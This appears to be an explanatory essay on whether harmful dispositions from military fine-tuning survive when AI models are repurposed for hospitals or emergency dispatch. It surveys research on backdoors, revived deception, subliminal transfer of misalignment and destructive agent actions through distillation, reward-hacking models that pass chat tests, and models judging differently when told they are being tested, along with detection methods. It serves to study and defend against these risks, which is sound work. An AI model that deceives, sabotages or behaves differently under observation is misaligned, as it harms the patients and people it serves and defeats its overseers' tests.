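These cue tests don't show whether a behaviour that no longer responds to cues would return after slight retraining. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested this on models trained to remove deception. In one version, deception stayed at 2% to 3% after retraining on ten deceptive examples but reached 88.3% after 25. Judging whether the original deception survived requires a comparison with a never-deceptive model retrained on the same examples. The retraining data may not need to be harmful. *Alignment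 Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which small amounts of loosely related, benign text revived knowledge that models had seemed to unlearn.

### How much the remaining behaviour matters

Retraining also lowers the cued rate, which is one reason for optimism. In the original insecure-code experiment, prompts that evoked coding raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%. The later test's prompts were not identical, but its cued rate of 0.41% is still a very large improvement. A hospital that retrained a military model on 10,000 good examples would probably be much safer than one that used it unchanged.

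The experiments are also small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. They used supervised fine-tuning on data chosen to be harmful, while a real military model's training would be larger and more varied. That is a good reason not to apply their exact rates to a hospital, but a weaker reason to expect less misalignment to remain, because more remained in the more realistic Anthropic study.

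Training a model on its own answers can also reduce the effect. Dubiński and colleagues had models generate harmful answers under an inoculation instruction, then trained each model on either its own answers or another model's. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated the training instruction. In the last row, the test prompt used a similar classroom framing instead.

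| Model and training data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

A likely reason is that a model's own answers under the instruction are already probable, so training has less to change. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's false answers, the cued rate was 3.1% with the reasoning behind those answers included and 6.3% with it removed from the same data. The reasoning may help by giving an innocent explanation for each false answer, such as that the user wanted a game.

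These methods change the harmful training itself, so only the military developer could have used them, and they are of limited use to a hospital. They also did little for Qwen3-32B. The results don't show whether civilian retraining on the model's own answers would remove more of an existing disposition.

### A targeting model in a dispatch room

In a hypothetical example, a contractor fine-tunes a model on targeting reports, each with grid coordinates, a description of several sites and a priority list. The model learns to rank sites by their value to a military operation. A county later buys it to help emergency dispatchers and retrains it on 10,000 past calls. In tests with street addresses, the model ranks incidents by danger to life, as it should.

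Suppose a flood cuts off a valley, and rescue teams send the retrained model grid coordinates and ask it to prioritise a damaged radio mast, a bridge and a farmhouse with two people on the roof. If the old disposition has survived and a cue such as the coordinates triggers it, the model might put the mast and the bridge first. A busy dispatcher might take this as sensible advice to protect communications and roads, since it would not sound malicious.

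No experiment has tested this case. The nearest evidence is *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which shows that behaviour that is right in its training context can carry over to contexts where it is wrong. The ranking could therefore go wrong in the dispatch room even if the targeting data contained nothing malicious.

Emergency dispatch is a harder case than a hospital ward because rescue teams may send old cues such as grid references every day, while a nurse may never type one. If 1,000 prompts a day contained such cues and the model misbehaved on 0.41% of them, it would give about four bad answers a day. That rate comes from a different model answering open questions, so the calculation only illustrates how a small rate adds up when cues are common.

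A large retraining set may also contain few examples that correct the old behaviour. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 calls include both grid coordinates and a priority list, and in 270 of those, ranking by military value gives the same order as ranking by danger to life. The model would already get those 270 right, and, as the gradient calculation showed, examples that a model already gets right do little to change it. Only the other 30 would train the model not to rank by military value on calls of this kind.

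The resemblance also makes the model more likely to treat a civilian request as its old task. A request to rank sites by grid coordinates, for example, is much closer to targeting than a question about sedation is. Some of the cued prompts in Mai and Kaczér's experiment could be read as requests for advice on the subject of the harmful training. With generic safety data, the legal model gave misaligned answers to 75.5% of these, compared with 35.9% of clearly unrelated requests. Even with safety data that included the old situations, the rates were 20.6% and 3.3%.

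The similarity between the model's old and new tasks can help the county if it chooses its retraining data well. The OpenAI results suggest that training on the original subject reverses more of the old behaviour than training on a different one. A few hundred flood and mountain-rescue cases, with grid coordinates and lists that the old and new ranking rules would order differently, might therefore reverse more of it than thousands of ordinary calls. To write these cases, the county would need to know that the model once ranked targets and what rule it used.

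## Distilled copies, and combat vision and control systems in civilian use

A county can retrain a targeting model only if it has the weights. A developer without them might train a civilian model on the targeting model's answers, keeping only harmless ones about road closures and ambulance rotas. Experiments show that the new model can still pick up tendencies that a reader would not find in those answers, mainly when both models started from the same base model.

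### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out the basic procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining answers without seeing the system prompt, and researchers then ask it for its favourite animal.

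Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, chose cats 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers alone does not cause the effect. Cloud and colleagues also found that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

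*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student model that says "cat" may have acquired only the concept its teacher favoured, not a preference for it. A student of a military model might similarly mention force more often without recommending it more often. Three other studies are more relevant to a hospital because they measured harmful behaviour.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers on harmful answers about subjects such as medicine and sport. The teachers then answered benign questions on 29 topics, and another model removed any misaligned answers. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts. They collected its plans for safe tasks, discarded any that mentioned deletion, and tested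 the student on ambiguous tasks such as dealing with a suspicious file. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a student only on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board.

| Student's behaviour | Training data | Original model | Control student | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Filtered answers to benign questions | 6.7% | – | 57.6% |
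| Misaligned answers | Answers to mathematics problems | 6.7% | – | 25.6% |
| Destructive first action | Filtered plans for safe tasks | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% | at most 7.3% | 58.3% |

The control in the third row learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions instead of destructive ones. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs that ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so a developer could get a fairly safe student or a dangerous one from the same training procedure. Filtering may also have helped pass on the teacher's tendency to delete. In those runs it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and which tasks remained may have depended on that tendency. When Dang and colleagues added a language model as a second filter, it removed one of 1,200 plans and the students did not become safer.

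A student can also inherit behaviour that depends on a cue. *Beyond Owls* describes a teacher that learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. But Dang and colleagues found that their students did not inherit destructive behaviour from a teacher that showed it only after a trigger phrase, perhaps because that teacher had learned the behaviour less firmly. The French and chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than text alone, so a developer who can only collect a military model's written answers would probably get weaker transfer.

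A teacher model can pass on its tendencies without writing the training data. Askin and colleagues had students write their own answers while the misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token, and 67.2% of the students' later answers were misaligned. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass from a judge model to a student through the scores the judge gives the student's answers. A civilian developer who used a military model only to grade answers could therefore transfer some of the military model's tendencies to the new model.

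### Why a shared parent matters

A short derivation shows how imitation on unrelated prompts can transfer a tendency. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and f(θ) the list of a model's outputs on the training prompts. Earlier training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. To a first approximation, its outputs are

$$f(\theta_0 + \Delta_T) \approx f(\theta_0) + J\Delta_T,$$

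where J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

$$\Delta_S = -\eta J^\top \big(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0+\Delta_T)\big) \approx \eta J^\top J \Delta_T.$$

The inner product of the two changes shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

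$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \Delta_T^\top J^\top J \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction, whatever the prompts are about. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's earlier training left its outputs on those prompts unchanged to first order. Number sequences can carry a preference for cats because the weights that changed with the preference also slightly affect the numbers.

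The result applies to the whole change in the weights, not to each tendency separately. Suppose a military model has two weights, one for military vocabulary and one for favouring force, and training moved them by 1 and 0.1. If J = (1, −1), then JΔ_T is 0.9 and the student's step is proportional to (0.9, −0.9). Its inner product with the teacher's change is positive, at 0.81, but the student has moved towards the vocabulary and away from force. A stronger result holds if the teacher's change was one small gradient step on some loss, since imitation then can't raise that loss, to first order. Military fine-tuning, though, takes thousands of steps on mixed material.

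Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, stress that the result covers only the student's first step and only a teacher that has stayed close to the starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that the teacher's training ignored. The student was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it learned to read 55% of digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. About 78% of its training steps pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit-reading, although the average cosine similarity was below 0.01. These small effects added up over many steps; when the researchers removed the helpful component from each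 step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

If the student starts from different weights, the square disappears. Its outputs have their own derivative J_S, and the part of its step due to the teacher's earlier training is ηJ_SᵀJ_TΔ_T. The inner product with Δ_T becomes

$$\eta\,(J_S\Delta_T)\cdot(J_T\Delta_T),$$

which can be negative. If the two networks have different designs, their weights don't correspond and the inner product has no meaning. In a digit experiment like Kitkana and Arora's, Li and colleagues got 75.2% accuracy from a shared start and 9.5% from a different one.

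The derivation does not rule out transfer between unrelated models, and the evidence is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered many subjects. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a Llama teacher raised a Qwen student's rate of destructive first actions from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, although one of the three runs ended well below the starting rate.

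### What a civilian copy of a military model might inherit

Military language models are often built on the same models a civilian developer would choose. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, is a military version of gpt-oss-20b, so a developer who fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on EdgeRunner's harmless answers would be using a teacher and a student that started from the same model. Using a student from a different model family would be an easy precaution.

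None of these experiments used a military teacher, and a military model may have no harmful tendency to pass on. The subject of the data also matters. In Li and colleagues' cat experiment, the student model preferred cats 34.3% of the time after training on answers to medical questions, compared with 90.8% after training on random numbers. Answers to ward questions might therefore pass on less of a teacher's tendency than meaningless data would, though 34.3% is still about ten times the original rate.

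Nief and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. Most of the language-model experiments used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights W₀ and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

B and A are narrow matrices. Their rank, r, limits how complex the addition can be, and α sets the size of the addition. Nief and colleagues found that the effect on animal preferences was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with an empty one.

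Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable channel. That seems right for the language models they tested, but it would do little to reassure a hospital, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model and takes little compute. The sensitivity to prompts also resembles conditional misalignment. A hospital could miss an inherited tendency if it tested its assistant with a system prompt different from the one in the assistant's training data.

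Repeated distillation does not seem to make inherited traits worse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive rounds of distillation and found that they generally faded or held steady. Distillation can also reduce misalignment. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, the students' misalignment fell close to the original model's level. A developer worried about a copy of EdgeRunner 20B could try the same method with gpt-oss-20b as the teacher.

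### Military vision projects in disaster work

Image-analysis software has been moving from defence to civilian work for longer than language models have. In 2020, Roll Call's *Pentagon using artificial intelligence to track wildfires, study chaos of combat* reported that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was tracking wildfires with tools from Project Maven, a programme for identifying objects in military imagery. "Tools" could mean trained weights, code or labelling software, and only reused weights could carry over a disposition from Maven's training.

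The contractor CrowdAI's account suggests that the wildfire model was new. According to CrowdAI (2020), JAIC hired the company in 2018, and the award paid for FireNet, which outlines burning areas in real time. JAIC describes a system that analyses video from aircraft and separates active fire from unburned ground. CrowdAI (2023) described FireNet as still in use in California. FireNet could have started from Maven weights, but a model for outlining flames would have needed substantial retraining. It is unclear whether anyone has tested it for inherited errors. A fair test would be to train a general-purpose vision model on the same fire images and compare which fires each model missed.

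xView2 had military backing but no combat data. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, ran it as a prize competition for software that finds damaged buildings after disasters. SpaceNews reports that the images showed 550,230 buildings in ten countries and came from a commercial open-data programme. Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019), in *xBD*, who included staff from the Defense Department, built the dataset for disaster relief. By autumn 2020 the project had a prototype in testing, according to AFCEA's *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence*. The military contributed money, staff and organisation, and a model trained only on these images would have no combat disposition to lose.

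Combat-tested drone software could carry over much more of its military training, because a company can sell the same flight code and trained weights to both an army and a mountain-rescue team. Buyers would want to know which parts were trained on combat data and which were ordinary code with settings they could change.

### A combat threshold in search and rescue

For a detector, which looks for things in images, the relevant disposition is what it flags. For a controller, which chooses a machine's movements, it is how the controller balances one kind of risk against another. Both depend on how much harm the developer thought a mistake would do.

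Suppose a detector estimates a probability p that a small section of an image, or tile, shows a person. Flagging the tile has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_false, where c_false is the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p·c_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The penalties here are illustrative assumptions. In combat, a false alarm might lead to a strike on a civilian, so suppose its penalty is 4 and the penalty for a miss is 1. The detector should then flag a tile only when the probability that it contains a target is above 80%. In search and rescue, a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a miss may mean a death, so suppose the penalties are 1 and 1,000. The threshold should then be about 0.1%.

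Suppose rescuers search 10,000 tiles after a flood, and the detector's probabilities are accurate. It gives 20 tiles a 90% chance of showing a person, 40 tiles 30% and 500 tiles 2%. On average, these groups contain 18, 12 and 10 people. The remaining 9,440 tiles, at about 0.01% each, contain about one more.

| | 80% threshold, set for combat | 0.1% threshold, set for rescue |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 18 | 40 |
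| People missed | 23 | 1 |
| False alarms | 2 | 520 |
| Total cost at combat prices | 31 | 2,081 |
| Total cost at rescue prices | 23,002 | 1,520 |

The detector is equally capable in both columns, so the combat threshold causes 22 deaths in the flood because of a disposition, not a lack of capability. Rescuers might not notice the problem, since nine out of ten alarms would be correct. They also can't check everything the detector doesn't flag. Drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day, more than experts on the scene could interpret, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025).

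Some combat systems, such as missile-warning systems, would have a low threshold because an undetected missile could kill their users. In civilian use, the same threshold might cause so many false alarms that people would stop responding.

If the threshold is a separate setting in the surrounding software, retraining the network on pictures of flood victims wouldn't correct it, but anyone who notices the problem can fix it by changing one number. The problem is harder to see if the developer trained the network itself to avoid false alarms, for example by counting each one 100 times as heavily as a miss. That divides the odds the detector learns by about 100. Tiles with a true 2% chance of showing a person would score about 0.02%, below even the rescue threshold, and the rescuers would miss the ten people in them. To correct this, the new owner would have to check the scores against rescue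 images with known answers.

### Biases that outlast new training data

Vision researchers had studied a related problem before the work on subliminal learning. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a model's biases could persist after developers adapted it to a new task, even when they had removed the bias from the new training data. This happened in models trained on ordinary image datasets, including ImageNet, where no one had planted a bias.

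In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that models inherited biases, but that fairly small changes to the new data could correct these biases, often with little loss of performance. The two findings are compatible if data without a bias is sometimes not enough to correct a model that already has one. The new data may have to be skewed in the opposite direction.

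Suppose nearly everyone in a combat detector's training video stood beside a vehicle, so the detector learned to treat a nearby vehicle as evidence of a person. Retraining it on rescue images in which vehicles don't predict where people are might weaken this association without removing it. Adding many pictures of people alone on rocks and roofs, and of empty cars, would counter it directly. But the new owner would first have to know or guess what the association was, as with the county's dispatch model.

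A copy made by distillation might avoid some of these problems. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher model to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student model to match the teacher's answers on handwritten digits only. In convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, almost none of the confusion passed to the student, even though both models started from the same weights. In a simple fully connected network, about 40% of it did. All of these networks were very small, so a rescue detector might behave differently.

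### Controllers that learn the wrong goal

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can act skilfully towards a goal its developer never intended. Langosco and colleagues named this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and demonstrated it in simple video games. In one game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles, but it used that skill to reach the end of the level, which had only coincided with the reward during training.

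A combat drone could learn a similar substitute. If everyone it met in training was armed, staying away from people would be a good way to avoid being shot down. In a mountain rescue, where nobody shoots at it, the same habit would keep it away from the climber it was looking for. Further training on deliveries to empty landing pads would not correct the habit, because avoiding people would not hurt the drone's performance there.

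Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training could reduce the problem. A newer test, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), suggests that variety alone may not be enough. Agents trained for the best average score across randomly varied grid worlds still learned the wrong goal. Methods based on regret did better, though not perfectly. The regret of a policy π in an environment e is how far its score V falls short of the best possible score there, and the ideal is to minimise the worst case:

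$$\min_\pi \max_e \big[V^*(e) - V^\pi(e)\big].$$

If one training flight in a thousand requires the drone to approach someone, and every flight is worth the same, a drone that always stays away loses at most 0.1% of its average score. Its regret on that one flight is as large as it can be, so training on the worst case would concentrate on that flight. The rescue team would still have to think to include such a flight among the possible environments.

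## Tests and legal rules for a repurposed model

Retraining may fail to correct a behaviour in situations nobody thought to include, and tests may miss it for the same reason. The fourth premise is that ordinary tests miss what remains of a military disposition. Whether they do depends largely on which prompts the tester chooses and how many.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a hospital puts 300 standard safety questions to its retrained assistant and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

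$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an unwanted behavior never appears in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So 300 trials without the behavior put its rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of prompt the hospital sampled.

Answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that correlation among these answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. When the variance triples, 300 answers carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 3%. Detecting small differences between models requires much larger samples. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%,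 a test needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

Standard questions are still an easy way to find behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts. But many of them are harmful requests, which test whether a model complies, not whether it causes harm without being asked.

### Prompts with cues

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's prompts contains a cue from its military training, and that the cue triggers misbehaviour 10% of the time. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. The chance that 300 ordinary prompts reveal at least one failure is

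$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{300} \approx 3\%.$$

If all 300 prompts contain the cue, the chance of catching the problem is 1 − 0.9³⁰⁰, or almost exactly 100%. At 10 million uses a day, the cue would appear 10,000 times a day and the assistant would misbehave about 1,000 times. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of catching the problem, but only 29 prompts that contain the cue.

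The tester will rarely know which cue works, so it makes sense to try many cues a few times each. Military ranks, grid references and the old system prompt are obvious candidates. If the hospital divides its 300 prompts among ten cues and one of them works, the 30 prompts with that cue will reveal the problem about 96% of the time. If none of the ten works, the test is little better than one with ordinary prompts.

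### Agentic tasks and slight retraining

An agentic test examines what the model does with its software tools. A hospital might simulate its drug-ordering system and check whether the assistant ever orders a sedative without a prescription or uses a colleague's login. This test is essential if the assistant will take actions as well as answer questions, because Anthropic's reward-hacking models passed chat tests after safety training but still misbehaved in agentic ones. Each run takes longer than a single question, so samples tend to be small, and 30 clean runs only put the failure rate below about 10%. The tester can add cues too, such as a referral letter from a military clinic among the files.

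A tester can look for behaviour that neither ordinary prompts nor cues reveal by slightly retraining the model and its sibling and comparing the results. The tester could retrain copies of both models on 10, 25 and 50 examples of the old behaviour. Some trials should use unrelated examples, such as text in a new tone of voice, because retraining on a new tone was enough to restore a backdoor in the Llama experiments.

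The tester has to guess the old behaviour in order to write the examples. If the assistant learns no faster than its sibling, that is evidence only about the behaviour in those examples.

### Measuring drift with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's instrument measures changes in a model's dispositions after someone modifies it. It has 30 questions about whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Another language model classifies the answers.

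Each model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this null test on the resource questions for 40 models and settings, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance. With 30 questions, the instrument could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning.

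Kaplan then fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The comparison model had trained only on correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the results for Qwen.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in aligned answers about resources, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
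| The same, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| The same, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct answers. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of this change. Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in under 2% of the replies checked, so the model did not seem to be covering up bad plans. The training answers contained no written reasoning, so training may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first.

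A hospital should therefore test its assistant with the reasoning setting it will use, and again with reasoning off if the model allows it. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, has three levels of reasoning effort, and a busy ward may choose the lowest for speed. Kaplan compared only small models and tested them straight after the harmful training, without any later benign retraining.

Test results also depend on which questions are asked. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of question, the overall score did not change even though answers to some kinds clearly did. None of Kaplan's three final question sets covers a tendency to favour force, so a hospital would have to write its own questions about that.

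### Looking inside the model

A buyer with the weights can also look for traces of earlier training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study later published at ICLR 2026, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations,

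$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big),$$

where i is the text and j the position of the token. They then looked up which words the model associates with this difference, and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered neutral prompts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", and a request for a clean joke produced investment tips.

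The team gave these clues to an AI investigator, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. An investigator without the clues did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces are strongest when all the training examples share a subject. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data weakened them considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no investigator's average score reached the pass mark. Broad chat training left little or no trace. EdgeRunner 20B was trained on 1.6 million records covering many military subjects, so its traces might be faint.

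The method is also better at revealing what a model was trained on than what dispositions it acquired. A hospital might use it to learn that a model was trained on targeting reports, and so which cues to try, but still not know whether the model favours force. The hospital should make the comparison before doing its own retraining, because the most recent narrow training can account for most of the measured difference.

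Internal measurements can also mislead without a sibling model for comparison. Kaplan measured a pattern associated with power-seeking in Qwen. Training on correct medical advice moved the pattern about twice as far as the harmful content then did, although the correct advice had not made the model's behaviour less aligned.

#### Searching for a trigger

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* looks for backdoors without the original model or any hint about the trigger:

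1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often recite training examples in response, including the trigger.
2. It finds strings that recur in this text.
3. It puts each candidate string before ordinary prompts and scores three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers depart from the usual ones.
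4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a hostile phrase and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as before, a sample of 13 only puts the false-alarm rate below about 21%. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because fragments often work too.

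A leftover military disposition would be harder to find. The scanner searches for a fixed string, while an accidental cue is more likely to be a topic or writing style. The last step also requires a way to score the bad behaviour, and the study scored only fixed replies and insecure code. Most of the models had no further training after the backdoor training, and later civilian training might make a model less likely to reproduce old examples. The first step could still be useful on a military model before retraining, because any military records the model reproduced would suggest cues to test.

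#### Asking the model how it has changed

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models can report how fine-tuning has changed them. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models and measured how each version's compliance with harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. When asked directly whether they had become safer, riskier or neither, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 13% to 32% of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

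The team then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to turn a version's internal changes into a report. On versions and categories not seen in training, the adapter was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9% for Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. These results are far too weak to clear a model for use in a hospital. The adapter was also trained only on compliance with harmful requests, so it provides no evidence about harm a model might cause without being asked.

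#### What the tester needs

None of these methods strictly requires the military training data, but several require the parent model.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Standard questions | A way to send prompts |
| Prompts with cues | A way to send prompts, and the old training data or good guesses about it |
| Agentic tasks | The model and a simulation of the tools it will use |
| Slight retraining | The model's weights, and the parent's weights to build a sibling |
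| Kaplan's instrument | A way to send prompts to the model and to a comparison model |
| Activation differences | The weights of the model and its parent |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model's own files |
| Self-reports with an adapter | The parent's weights, the fine-tuning changes as a separate file, and many other versions of the same parent with measured changes |

A civilian buyer may not have everything it needs to test a repurposed model. Military data may be classified, and a vendor may not say which parent model it used, as with EdgeRunner-Camo. A hospital that can use its assistant only through the vendor's server can't run tests that require the model's weights.

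### Tests of military judgement

Most publicly available safety tests for AI models leave out military law. *ARMOR 2025*, from Virginia Tech, tests models on it with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) had three language models draft the questions from the exact text of each rule, then checked every question by hand. The 21 models they tested rarely refused to answer, and average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

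The scores mainly measure a model's ability to pick the lawful option from three, and a model with that ability may still not act lawfully. High scores also don't identify a military model, because general-purpose models got them too.

An answer that is correct in war can be wrong in a hospital. One question in the test describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that the attack is permitted if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A hospital would not want its assistant to weigh patients' lives against an objective like this. The test would be more useful for a repurposed model if each question had a civilian counterpart, because the hospital could then see whether the model's reasoning changes with the setting.

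A model's judgement can also change when it is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

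The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 once it was added. This was mainly because success and domestic support mattered less, not because civilian deaths mattered more. A tester who announced the purpose of the test could therefore misjudge both how warlike a model is and how it makes decisions.

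The sentence may have signaled which values to apply, so the result doesn't show that the models were deceptive. It was also much blunter than most test prompts, and less obvious signs of a test may have less effect. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions as very test-like, but the most test-like questions about resources showed no more or less drift than the others. A hospital can reduce the problem by testing with real questions from its staff. Otherwise, a bound of 1% from 300 clean trials may apply only to prompts that look like tests.

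### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). Under *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, such a system comes within the Act if someone uses it for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. The organisation using it for the new purpose should then make sure that it complies, unless it already does. A vendor that sells one system for both military and civilian use has that responsibility itself. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding in themselves.

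The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for emergency dispatch and patient triage. According to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, the party with the main legal responsibility. A hospital that repurposes a military model could therefore take on duties that the model's vendor never had.

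The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies what the new provider can require from the initial one: technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This could give a hospital the model's history and the access that many of the tests above require.

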